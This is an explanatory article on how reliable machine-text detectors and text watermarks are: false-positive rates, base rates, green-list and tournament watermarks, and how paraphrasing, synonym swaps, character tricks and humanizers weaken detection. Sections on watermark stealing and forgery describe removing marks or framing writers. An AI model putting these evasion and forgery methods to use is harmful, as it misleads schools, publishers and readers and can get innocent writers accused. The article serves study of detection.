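# How reliable is machine-text attribution after paraphrasing and editing?

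## What a detector claims and how its errors are counted

Machine-text attribution is the attempt to tell from a text whether a language model wrote it, and sometimes which model. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone can get pages of fluent prose from one in seconds. This has made work for people who receive writing from strangers. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, said the magazine received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and double that by February 2023, and that he had to close its submissions page for a time. Other editors now run manuscripts through a detector, a program that scores a text for how likely it is to be machine-written, but Clarke does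 not.

NPR also interviewed Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter who has written nonfiction professionally for more than twenty years. She sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who emailed her that several detectors had flagged it as machine-generated. McGraw says she wrote every word herself. The client confirmed that she had screened the sample but said she chose another writer for experience and fit. McGraw believes she lost the job because of the flags. Outsiders cannot establish who wrote the sample or why the client chose someone else. The client had only the detectors' verdicts, which do not show how often the same programs flag prose that a professional wrote herself.

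The percentage a detector reports is easy to misread. In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from a book she had published in 2019, and one detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written one of them. Other detectors use percentages differently. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, Freddie deBoer complains that many readers take "100% AI" from the commercial detector Pangram to mean complete confidence, when it means the portion of the text that the program flags as AI. Neither kind of percentage is the probability that a person who hands in a flagged text used a machine. That probability also depends on facts about the pool of texts, which a detector cannot determine from the text it is checking.

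### Three questions and three methods

McGraw's client presumably wanted to know whether McGraw had written the sample, but the detectors tested whether a machine had. An essay that a student bought from a classmate should pass a detector even though the student didn't write it, and a writer may fail after asking a chatbot to tidy her own draft. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, a survey by Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), separates the human-or-machine question from the questions of which model or which person wrote a text. It also includes the awkward case of text that a person and a model wrote together.

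The question of which model wrote a text can be very fine-grained, and *Every Step Counts* (2025) extends it to which version of a model did. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, cites a classifier that distinguishes the output of closely related systems, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with more than 97% accuracy, though on computer programs rather than prose. The question of which person wrote a text is much older than language models. In the Unabomber case, Mikros recounts, twelve expressions, including "at any rate" and "clearly", linked an anonymous manifesto to Ted Kaczynski's known writings. Such evidence requires samples of the suspect's writing, which a detector that only sorts human from machine text does not use.

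Three families of methods address these questions. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider puts into its model's word choices and can later test for, so it can identify only text from providers that embed one. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024. According to Anthropic's help page, Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 onward will produce watermarked text, but so far only eligible organisations can test for the mark.

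Detectors for unmarked text need no help from the provider. Some measure perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text, on the theory that machine text is more predictable than human text. Others are classifiers trained on large numbers of human and machine examples.

Stylometry measures habits of style, such as how often a writer uses "the" or "of", and compares them across texts. Scholars developed it to tell human authors apart, and researchers now also apply it to machine text.

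### What happens to a text before anyone tests it

Few texts reach a detector in the form in which a person or a model first produced them. The changes that matter most for detection are these:

- Machine paraphrase: a model rewrites the text in other words and keeps the meaning. Researchers often use DIPPER, a paraphrasing model from 2023.
- Synonym swaps, which leave the sentences standing and exchange single words. In the tests that Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, ran on nine detectors, the swaps typically touched about a fifth of a document's words.
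- Character tricks, such as zero-width characters that no reader can see, or Cyrillic and Greek letters that look like Latin ones. The page looks the same, but the program reads different tokens.
- Small surface damage: extra spaces, misspellings, missing articles, odd capitals.
- Humanizers, commercial tools that rewrite machine text so that detectors pass it as human. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, included one, StealthGPT, in their comparison of commercial detectors.
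- Grammar correction, proofreading and translation by machine, which people mostly apply to their own writing. Anthropic warns, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), that its watermark may turn up in human text that Claude only proofread, formatted or translated.
- Editing by hand, where someone revises machine text or mixes it with sentences of their own.

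Paraphrasing and invisible characters are not always signs of evasion. The same paraphrasing model can disguise a chatbot's essay or smooth the wording of a person's own cover letter, and ordinary formatting can put an invisible character in an honest document.

### Threshold, false-positive rate and detection rate

A detector gives each text a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as a flag. That cut-off is the threshold. Once it is in place, a test on texts of known origin yields two rates. The detection rate is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags; papers call it the true-positive rate, or TPR. The false-positive rate, or FPR, is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. In counts, as *AEyeDE* (2026) sets them out:

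detection rate = TP / (TP + FN)  FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

Here TP and FN count the machine texts that the detector caught and missed, and FP and TN count the human texts that it flagged and cleared. Each rate uses only one kind of text, so adding more texts of the other kind doesn't change it. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, depends on the mix of texts and can make a useless detector look good. If a tenth of the texts are machine-written, a program that never flags anything is 90% accurate.

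Raising the threshold lowers the FPR and usually the detection rate too, so a vendor who advertises only one of them tells the buyer very little. Shill and Nandi fix the FPR first. They split their human documents in half, set the threshold at the score that only 1% of the first half exceed, and measure everything on the second half. They use separate texts because a threshold fitted to one set can give a different FPR on another. Their FPR stayed close to 1%, at 1.1% and 0.9% on two collections, pooled over the nine detectors. A common alternative, Youden's method, picks the threshold at which the detection rate exceeds the FPR by the widest margin. It weights a percentage point of false accusations the same as a percentage point of missed machine text, which few schools or publishers would knowingly accept. Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution decide the highest FPR it will tolerate,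 such as 0.5%, and then compare detectors at that cap. Commercial vendors do not disclose their thresholds, so a customer who relies on the default verdict accepts a trade-off the vendor chose.

An FPR also depends on the texts used to measure it. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of one group's writing may wrongly flag far more of another's. The best-known example is the higher rate for non-native writers of English.

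Studies disagree about whether a human text still counts as "human-written" after a language model has rewritten it. Shill and Nandi ran human documents through DIPPER, and Binoculars, a detector that compares two language models' readings of a text, flagged 14% of the results at its 1% FPR threshold. They count those flags as false accusations. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, a benchmark of matched texts, had language models rewrite human articles and stories, and Binoculars flagged 15% of the results, also at 1% FPR. They count those flags as correct detections and treat the low rate as a failure to detect. The two studies used different rewriting models and source texts, so the similarity of the figures is partly coincidence. Perrone and Romano distinguish where the content came from and who produced the final wording, and an error rate for edited text means little unless the tester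 says which of the two makes a text "machine-written".

### Why a good AUROC can hide a poor detector

Many papers avoid choosing a threshold and report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As a summary of how well the scores separate the two groups it is reasonable. As a guide to what happens when someone sets a strict threshold and starts flagging people, it can mislead badly. These are five of Shill and Nandi's nine detectors on unedited text, in order of AUROC:

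| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.874 | 24% |
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 74% |
| Lastde | 0.840 | 41% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo version) | 0.828 | 69% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL version) | 0.763 | 58% |

A detector can have a higher AUROC than another and still catch fewer machine texts at a low false positive rate (FPR). In an invented example with 100 human and 100 machine texts, detector A gives five human texts the highest scores and ranks the other 95 below every machine text. A machine text therefore outscores a human text in 95% of pairs, for an AUROC of 0.95. But a 1% FPR allows only one false flag, so the threshold must be above every machine text, and A detects none of them. Detector B ranks 74 machine texts above all the human ones and the other 26 below them. Its AUROC is 0.74, but it catches 74% of the machine texts with no false flags.

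AUROC averages over every pairing of a human text with a machine text, including the many that are easy to tell apart. The detection rate at 1% FPR depends on the few human texts that look most like machine text, whose writers risk being falsely accused. Editing can widen the gap between the two measures. In Perrone and Romano's tests, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.990 on text written entirely by a model to 0.874 on human text rewritten by a model, and its detection rate at 1% FPR fell from 91% to 31%.

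### From rates to people

To work out how likely it is that a flagged essay was flagged wrongly, a teacher needs the base rate, which is the share of texts in the pool that are machine-written, as well as these two rates.

Take 1,000 essays, of which 10% are machine-written, and a detector with the figures of Binoculars in the table. Of the 100 machine-written essays it flags 74 and misses 26. Of the 900 human-written essays it flags 1%, which is 9. The teacher has 83 flagged essays, and 9 of them, about one in nine, are the honest work of their authors. Now let the FPR be 5%, with the detection rate unchanged. The false flags rise to 45, and 38% of the flagged students are innocent. (If the teacher got there by lowering the threshold on the same detector, it would also catch more machine text. Even if it caught all 100, 31% of the flags would be false.)

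| Machine-written, of 1,000 | FPR | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 74 | 9 | 11% |
| 100 | 5% | 74 | 45 | 38% |
| 10 | 1% | about 7 | about 10 | 57% |
| 500 | 1% | 370 | 5 | 1% |

The last two rows show the same detector at different base rates. Most of its flags are wrong when one text in a hundred is machine-written, but hardly any are wrong when half the texts are. Forensic scientists separate the strength of the evidence from the base rate by reporting a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a finding is under one explanation than under the other, and they leave the base rate to whoever decides the case. Here the likelihood ratio is 74% divided by 1%, or 74.

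When students who use chatbots paraphrase to evade a detector, a larger share of the students it still flags are innocent. Suppose paraphrasing halves the detection rate to 37% while honest students write as before. The 9 false flags remain, but there are now only 37 correct ones, so the false share rises from 11% to 20%.

Checking an essay with a second detector adds less evidence than it seems to. If two detectors each had an FPR of 1% and erred independently, both would flag the same honest essay once in 10,000 times. But many detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a passage is, as the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch explained to NPR. Detectors that rely on the same signal will tend to make the same mistakes, so several flags on McGraw's sample may be little more evidence than one.

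The best commercial detectors now do much better than the one in the example, at least on text that nobody has edited. The research group Epoch AI tested versions available in June 2026 on 495 human passages from before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. All three caught at least 99% of the passages that models wrote from a short, plain prompt, but they missed between 10% and 18% when the model had first read five samples of an author's work and imitated the style. Zero false flags in 495 passages is a strong result, but a detector with a true FPR of 0.6% would still get it about one time in twenty. The passages also came from only 99 authors, five from each, and if an author's five passages tend to be flagged or cleared together, a true rate as high as 3% is hard to rule out. The number of false flags among the 900 honest essays could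 therefore be anywhere from 0 to 27.

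## How text watermarks work and what rewriting does to them

Researchers have to measure an ordinary detector's false-positive rate by running it on human writing and counting the flags, and even a test on 495 passages leaves considerable uncertainty. A watermark's false-positive rate can be calculated in advance, because the provider chooses the pattern at random and keeps it secret, so a human writer can match it only by luck. How much of the pattern remains after rewriting has to be measured by experiment, and in most of the recent experiments paraphrasing removed much of it.

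### The green-list scheme

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), and much of the later work on text watermarks starts from it. An unmarked language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The scheme intervenes between the scoring and the draw, and again when someone tests a text:

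1. A program feeds a secret key and the last few tokens, called the context, into a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. That output sorts the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. A different context gives a different split.
3. The program adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token. The model then draws its next token as usual.
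4. Anyone with the key can later rebuild the green list at each position of a text and count how many of the tokens were green.

The boost multiplies the odds of drawing a green token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If many next tokens are plausible and the green ones have a combined probability of 25%, the boost raises that to 71%. But if a single red token has a probability of 99.9%, it is still chosen more than 99% of the time. The watermark therefore accumulates mainly in passages where many wordings are plausible.

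An unmarked text of T tokens should contain about γT green ones. If the detector finds G of them, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

which is the surplus of green tokens measured in standard deviations, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, chance alone would give about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. A watermarked text might have 110, for a z-score of about 9.8, which human text would almost never reach by chance. If the threshold is z = 4, the detector flags a text of this length when it has at least 75 green tokens. About one in 16,000 unmarked texts would reach that count.

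If a rewrite leaves 40% of the signal in the marked text, the surplus falls from 60 green tokens to 24. The detector then counts 74 green tokens and z is about 3.9, one token short of the threshold, so the text passes as unmarked. That count is still strong evidence of a watermark, since only about one unmarked text in 9,000 would have that many green tokens. A detector with its threshold set for a 1% FPR would need only about 65, so it would flag the text. Whether a watermark survives a rewrite therefore depends on the threshold as well as on the rewrite.

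### Schemes that change only the randomness

The boost can make the model's output worse because it changes the probabilities the model draws from. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *VOW* that a small language model solved 81% of a set of school mathematics problems without a watermark, 78% with their own green-list watermark, and 74% to 76% with two versions of the Kirchenbauer scheme.

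Another family of schemes leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but uses a key to choose each token, instead of sampling at random. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed one in 2022. The program uses the key and the context to compute a number r_i between 0 and 1 for each candidate token i, then picks the token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i), where p_i is the probability the model gave it. Suppose the model gives "overcast" 60% and "grey" 40%, and the key yields 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.9 for "grey". The results are 0.32 and 0.77, so the program picks "grey". The numbers change with the context, and over many contexts the program picks each word exactly as often as the model's probabilities require. A detector with the key recomputes the numbers and checks whether those for the words in the text tend to be higher than one half, the average in unmarked text.

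Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each token through a knockout tournament instead. The model draws a set of candidate tokens from its own probabilities. In each round, the key and the context assign every candidate a 0 or a 1, and the candidates meet in pairs. A 1 beats a 0, and a random draw settles ties. The final winner becomes the next token. Every token is equally likely to be assigned a 1, so averaged over keys the tournament favors no word, but the tokens in the finished text have more 1s than chance would produce. Google tested this on about 20 million live responses from its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference in user ratings between watermarked and unwatermarked responses.

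Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares the watermark to a board game whose players move by successive digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The moves are as random as before, but someone who knows pi can tell from the record of a game that the moves came from its digits.

All these schemes need a choice between plausible words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only one word is right, so the watermark can't be added there. The same is true of much computer code, and of any passage where one wording is much more likely than any other.

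### Why the false-positive rate does not depend on the writer's English

The test's null hypothesis is that the writer did not have the key. In that case, every token has a chance γ of being green, regardless of what it is or who chose it. A language learner's plain sentences collect green tokens at the same rate as a novelist's, because the function that sorts the vocabulary does not depend on the writer. Detectors for unmarked text score the prose itself, so plain prose can look machine-made.

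Luan and colleagues checked the calculations on a million unwatermarked web texts. They ran their own detector and two versions of Kirchenbauer's: LeftHash, which uses one token of context, and SelfHash, which uses four.

| FPR the threshold should give | Expected false flags | VOW | LeftHash | SelfHash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 8,113 | 10,939 | 7,700 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 747 | 1,218 | 1,514 |
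| 0.01% | 100 | 75 | 139 | 409 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 6 | 10 | 136 |

The false-positive rates in the VOW and LeftHash columns are close to what the theory requires, and no detector for unmarked text has a comparable record at one in 100,000. SelfHash's rate looks fine at 1% but is far too high at stricter thresholds. A university that used it expecting to wrongly flag one text in 100,000 would wrongly flag about one in 7,000.

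The guarantee assumes that each token is an independent draw, but repetition breaks this assumption. The same word after the same context always gets the same colour, so when a text repeats one phrase twenty times, the detector counts the same few colours twenty times. If they happen to be green, the score is inflated. Luan and colleagues correct for this by counting each distinct pair of context and token only once. Without this correction, a detector would be most likely to falsely flag writers who reuse a small stock of phrases, as some learners of English do.

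A scheme with one green list for the whole text has another weakness. If "the" and "is" happen to be on the list, ordinary English will contain many green tokens without any watermark. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) uses such a fixed list and corrects for this by subtracting the number of green tokens the model would likely have produced without the watermark. The correction centres the scores of unmarked text near zero, but the scores of human text vary more than those of the model's own text. When the threshold was set for a 1% false-positive rate using only the model's own unmarked text, it flagged 4.7% of human texts on one model and 2.9% on another. The researchers then took the strictest of four thresholds, each set on a different kind of unmarked text, and the false-positive rate on fresh texts was between 0.4% and 1.3%. The rate was still as high as 5.5% on unmarked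 text that a model had produced by always choosing its most likely next token, which makes the prose very predictable.

No formula gives the false positive rate of a watermark that a neural network learns, so it has to be measured. In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set the detection threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on human web text, then measured 1.06% on other human web text and 1.28% on unmarked output from the base model. These rates are good, but they may not hold for other kinds of text. The human texts in all three studies came from general collections of web writing, not from learners of English. This hardly matters for the pure green-list test, because its argument covers any writer without the key, but it leaves a gap in the evidence for learned and fixed-list watermarks.

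Short texts mostly lead to missed watermarks rather than false flags. With a threshold set for one false flag in 100,000, VOW caught 93.6% of marked texts at 100 tokens and 99.4% at 200. The scheme of te Lintelo and colleagues, which marks only some positions, caught about half of its texts at 100 tokens. The chance of a false flag does need to be calculated exactly for short texts, because the usual bell-curve approximation can be too low. It puts the chance of z = 4 at about one in 30,000, but the exact figure for the 200-token example was one in 16,000.

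### What rewriting does to the count

The colour of a token depends on the token itself and on the context before it, which together form a window. With a context of two tokens, replacing one token changes its own window and those of the next two tokens, and the colour of each is redrawn at random. If somebody replaces a randomly chosen quarter of the tokens, a window of three stays intact with a probability of 0.75³, or 42%, which is about the 40% in the worked example. A context of one token would keep 56% of the signal, and a context of four only 24%. Luan and colleagues saw the same ordering when they varied the context length of their own scheme.

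A longer text can make up for a weaker signal, but it has to be much longer. The table gives the approximate length at which half of the texts would cross the threshold in a scheme like the one in the example.

| Share of the signal left | Tokens needed at z = 4 | Tokens needed at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33 | 11 |
| 40% | 210 | 70 |
| 20% | 830 | 280 |
| 10% | 3,300 | 1,100 |

Halving a watermark's signal quadruples the length of text needed to detect it. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty et al., 2023), a survey of the field, cites a follow-up study by Kirchenbauer's group to report that paraphrasing only dilutes a watermark, and that enough text makes it detectable again. The arithmetic is right, but it helps someone who can collect a month of posts from one account much more than a teacher with one essay.

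In OpenAI's own tests, its new watermark catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target FPR of 1%, but 17% once a quarter of the words have changed (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Suppose those rates hold for the earlier class of 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, and assume generously that all 100 came from a marked model. If the essays are unedited, the detector correctly flags 80 and falsely flags 9. After the edits, it correctly flags 17 and still falsely flags 9, so about a third of the flagged students are innocent. A stricter threshold would clear nearly all of the innocent students but miss more of the edited essays.

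In an August 2026 study, te Lintelo and colleagues built a watermark into mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. They retrained three experts to favour green tokens and kept secret which three. To test a text, they run it through their own copy of the model, see where those experts would have been active, and count green tokens only there. Across eight models, the method caught 92.5% of marked texts of 300 tokens at 1% FPR. When another model, Qwen2.5-7B, paraphrased the texts from two of the eight, detection fell to 34.9% for OLMoE and 57.0% for DeepSeek. Paraphrasing replaces marked words and also changes which experts are active. The paraphrases kept the meaning of the originals. On a similarity scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical ones 1, they scored 0.63 against their originals, compared with 0.13 for two separate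 answers to the same prompt.

The OpenMark method of Xue and colleagues also builds the mark into the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. It trains the model and the detector's rule together, so the detector looks for the pattern the model has learned rather than the intended one. At 1% FPR it caught 92% of unedited texts, 32% after one paraphrase by Qwen3.5-9B and 17% after three. The best-known earlier method of this kind caught 25% and 12% after the same paraphrasing. Xue and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.90 after paraphrasing by DIPPER. Because the paraphrasers differ, this AUROC and the detection rates are not strictly comparable, but the contrast fits the rule that a method can have a good AUROC and still detect few texts at a strict threshold.

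Luan and colleagues tested several schemes against the same attacks, using 500 marked and 500 unmarked texts. After they replaced 30% of the eligible words with synonyms, their scheme, both Kirchenbauer versions and a neural one each still detected more than 85% of the marked texts, given enough tokens. This is consistent with OpenAI's 17% because only words such as nouns and verbs were eligible, so fewer than 30% of all words changed, and the marks were stronger to begin with. When GPT-3.5 Turbo or the far newer GPT-5.6 Luna rewrote the texts, Luan and colleagues' scheme detected fewer than 10% at every context length tested, and the researchers judged none of the schemes reliably detectable.

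| Watermark | Rewriting | Detected before | Detected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | a quarter of the words changed | about 80% | 17% |
| Mixture-of-experts, on OLMoE | one paraphrase, Qwen2.5-7B | 95.3% | 34.9% |
| Mixture-of-experts, on DeepSeek | one paraphrase, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6% | 57.0% |
| OpenMark | one paraphrase, Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 32% |
| OpenMark | three paraphrases, Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 17% |
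| VOW | one paraphrase, GPT-3.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna | over 99% | under 10% |

All results in the table are at a nominal 1% false positive rate, but the texts differ in length and kind, so the results are not a ranking. None of the paraphrasing used or required any knowledge of the watermark.

Paraphrasing did not raise the false-positive rate of te Lintelo and colleagues' detector, which flagged at most 1.1% of unmarked texts paraphrased in the same way. Binoculars, by contrast, flagged 14% of human documents after DIPPER had rewritten them. A watermark detector's false-positive rate stays low only if the paraphraser does not add a watermark itself. Someone who polishes her own cover letter with a watermarking model gets that model's watermark on it, and a student who has one company's chatbot rewrite an essay from another's may replace the first watermark with the second.

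### Marking sentences instead of words

A paraphrase can change a text's words and keep its meaning, so sentence-level schemes put the watermark in the meaning. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence and keeps one whose meaning falls in a "green" region. The program locates each candidate by its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the sentence's meaning. In SemStamp, an influential early design, the meaning of the previous sentence determines which region of the embedding space is green.

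Linking each sentence to the one before makes the design fragile. *AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when GPT-3.5 paraphrased 500 texts, the number of sentences changed in most of them. When a paraphraser splits a sentence in two, the detector looks for the next sentence in the wrong region, even if that sentence is unchanged. At an FPR of 5%, five times more lenient than in the tests above, paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 cut SemStamp's detection rate from 91% to 22%. Deleting a fifth of the sentences at random cut it to about 50%.

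AliMark drops the link. Its key is one long secret string of bits, and each sentence in turn carries the next few. The program reads a sentence's bits by comparing the sentence's embedding with a set of secret directions, one bit for each direction. To test a text, the detector tries the text as it stands and every version with one pair of neighbouring sentences merged or one sentence cut in half. It looks for the best alignment between the bits it reads and the secret string, allowing for insertions and deletions. A text of 20 sentences has 40 versions, including the unchanged one.

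Li and colleagues report that AliMark beats the earlier schemes under most paraphrasers, with the widest margins under the strong ones, DIPPER and GPT-3.5. They also argue that the extra attempts barely raise the scores of human text, whose bits are random in every version. But a detector that keeps the best of many scores gives human text many chances to score high, so its threshold has to be set on human texts put through the same search. A paraphraser that reorganises whole paragraphs can make changes that a single merge or split will not undo. There is also a proof that, under certain assumptions, someone willing to keep rewriting can remove any strong watermark.

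### Forged watermarks

*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that an outsider without the key can remove a watermark, which lets a guilty writer escape detection, or forge one, which could frame an innocent writer. A green list makes some words follow certain contexts more often than they would in unmarked text. By sending enough prompts to a marked model and comparing word frequencies, the researchers estimated the hidden rule well enough to imitate it. For less than $50, they could produce text that the detector classified as marked, or remove the mark from marked text. On average, they succeeded more than 80% of the time against schemes that researchers had considered safe.

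The designer therefore faces a trade-off in choosing the context length. Longer contexts recur less often, which makes the rule harder to estimate, but editing destroys them faster.

A publicly available detector can also let someone forge a watermark without the key. Luan and colleagues generated texts with an ordinary unmarked model, using the detector's output to choose between two candidate words at each position. With half the vocabulary green, at least one of two candidates is green 75% of the time. The detector flagged all 1,000 forgeries as watermarked at a threshold meant to flag only one unmarked text in 100,000. The null hypothesis, that the writer knew nothing of the pattern, was false for these texts because the detector's output had guided the choice of words.

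The obvious defence is to keep the detector private, and the leading providers are starting that way. But then a student accused because of a watermark cannot check the result. VOW is an attempt at a compromise. It lets the person who holds the text have it tested without showing it to the provider, and gives them a record that a third party can later verify without the key. The drawback is that a provider that cannot read the queries also cannot notice when a forger is sending them.

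The easiest way to frame someone for using AI is to paste their essay into Claude and ask for a thorough rewrite or a translation. This takes no cryptanalysis, and the result carries a genuine watermark. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. The watermark also contains no information about the user or the conversation. A positive result therefore doesn't show who ran the text through the model or when, so in a dispute the drafts and the file's chain of custody may matter more than the detector's z-score.

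### Who marks text today

Google applies SynthID to text from Gemini. Anthropic first committed to marking new models, but by early December 2026 the list in its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also covered older models back to Opus 3. The marking of these older models applies worldwide and, for nearly all of them, includes output through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. For six of them, the mark may be unreliable when a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

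OpenAI announced its text watermarking system on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. The system is called textGrain, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*. It covers eligible output of ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool, for users in the European Union, so an essay that a student in Ohio gets from ChatGPT carries no mark by default. Developers elsewhere who build on OpenAI's models can switch it on. Researchers get access to the detector first.

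Outsiders cannot easily judge how strong Claude's watermark is in practice. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, pointed out in August that Anthropic had published neither false-positive nor false-negative rates. In response to concerns about proofread text, Anthropic says the watermark attaches only to words that Claude chose, so a light proofread may leave too few of them to register. The arithmetic supports this for short documents. If a text carries only a tenth of the full signal, a detector needs about 1,100 tokens to reach even a 1% threshold half the time. But a long report that Claude has corrected throughout could well cross that threshold.

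Open-weight models are the largest gap in watermarking, because anyone can download the weights and run them. The schemes of Kirchenbauer, Aaronson and Google all add the mark when a token is drawn, and the person running the model controls that step and can leave out the marking to get unmarked text. The same applies to stolen weights, the case te Lintelo and colleagues had in mind.

Building the watermark into a model's weights helps, but ordinary customisation can still wear it away even when nobody is trying to remove it. OpenMark lost little when Xue and colleagues compressed the model. Its detection rate fell to 17% at a 1% false-positive rate after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Fine-tuning is the further training that people routinely give an open model to fit it to a task. Blending the marked model half and half with the original reduced OpenMark's detection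 rate to 28%. The mixture-of-experts mark held up better under fine-tuning, with a detection rate of 60% to 66% after 1,000 steps on ordinary web text. However, it protects only models with that architecture, and it made their text about 14% less predictable to another model, a rough sign of lost fluency.

A negative result is therefore limited evidence that a person wrote the text. Suppose the only alternative to a human writer is a watermarked version of ChatGPT. If OpenAI's watermark can be detected in 80% of unedited passages, a negative result on such a passage favours a human writer by a factor of about five. Once a quarter of the words have changed, the factor falls to 1.2, which is almost no evidence. It is even closer to 1 if the writer could have used an open-weight model or an unmarked version of ChatGPT.

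### What the law requires of text

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable way so that it can be detected as artificial. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. The duty does not apply to the extent that a system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's input. It took effect on 2 August 2026, with a deadline of 2 December for models already on the market, according to Axios. The Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems does not apply to Article 50, so the duty also covers open-weight models, even if users later alter or remove the mark.

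Under a separate paragraph of the article, publishers must disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The two rules combine oddly, as Stan noted, because a newspaper may print a fully machine-written article without a label if an editor has checked it, while an email that Claude only tidied may carry a hidden mark.

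The Act leaves the method of marking text to a Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, had signed the code by the end of July 2026. OpenAI helped draft it and supports it. Signatories commit to marking AI-generated content and to giving regulators, journalists, researchers, schools and others a way to test for the marks. According to the United Nations University, the code's glossary excludes text of fewer than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words. That threshold is sensible because longer text provides more evidence of a watermark, and it exempts many emails, posts and short exam answers.

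A European Commission (2026) study published in May turns the Act's terms into criteria for marking text. Robustness means the maturity of a technique and its resilience to editing. Reliability covers consistency across kinds of text and how hard the mark is to learn and forge. The study describes existing techniques as promising, with reservations. Judging by the paraphrase results above, none of the watermarks in those tests would score well for robustness, so whether they satisfy the Act would depend heavily on its qualifier "as far as is technically feasible".

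No U.S. federal law requires watermarks on text. According to CEPA, a Washington policy institute, California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put disclosures in images, video and audio, but not in text.

China has stricter rules. Since 1 September 2025, its labelling measures have required both a visible label and a metadata label. For text, the visible label is a notice or symbol at the start, at the end or at a suitable point in between. The metadata label records that the content is synthetic and which service produced it. The measures encourage hidden watermarks but do not require them. A visible notice is more useful to ordinary readers than a statistical pattern that only a key-holder can test, but it is easier to remove. If someone copies the paragraphs into a new document without the notice, the copy has neither label.

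## How detectors judge text that carries no watermark

When a text never had a watermark or has lost it, a detector can use only the words themselves. Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and similar methods use the text's perplexity, while RADAR and the leading commercial products are trained classifiers.

### How surprising each word is

To measure perplexity, a detector feeds the finished text through a language model and reads off the probability p that the model gave each token. The token's surprise is −ln p, which is 0 for a certainty and 4.6 for a token with a probability of 1%. The average surprise over the L tokens of a text is its log-perplexity:

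log PPL = −(1/L) Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Perplexity is e raised to this number, and the simplest detectors flag a text when its perplexity is low.

Suppose a tiny model reads "The otter swam." After "The" it gives each of 50 nouns a probability of 2%. After "The otter" it gives "swam" 60%, "slept" 30% and "sang" 10%. After any of these verbs it gives a full stop 90% and "again" 10%. The last column of the table shows the average surprise at each point if the model had chosen the token itself. For the verb, that is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or 0.90.

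| Token | Probability | Surprise | Average surprise of the model's own choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| otter | 2% | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| swam | 60% | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| full stop | 90% | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Total | | 4.53 | 5.14 |

If the sentence were "The otter sang.", the verb's surprise would be 2.30 and the total 6.32. The perplexity would be 8.2, compared with 4.5 for the first sentence, so a detector with a threshold of 6 would flag the sentence with "swam" and clear the one with "sang".

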